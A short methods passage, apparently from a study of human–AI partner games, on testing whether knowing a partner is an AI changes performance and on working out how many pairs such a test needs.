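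To study how beliefs about a partner affect people, researchers could tell half of the participants truthfully what their partner is, and tell the rest only that it may be a person or an AI. If people who know their partner is an AI do as well as those who aren't sure, there is little reason to disguise it. Everyone should say at the end what they thought their partner was, with "not sure" as a separate answer, so that people who have no idea don't count as having guessed AI. Half of all participants should also answer after the first round, before they know how the game will turn out. Comparing them with the other half would show whether the early question made people suspicious.

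The number of pairs depends on how small a difference matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

pairs, where σ is the standard deviation of the pairs' scores. If σ is 15 points, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 36 pairs in each group, close to the 32 to 39 in the second tangram experiment. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 142, and the human pairs alone would then require 284 people.
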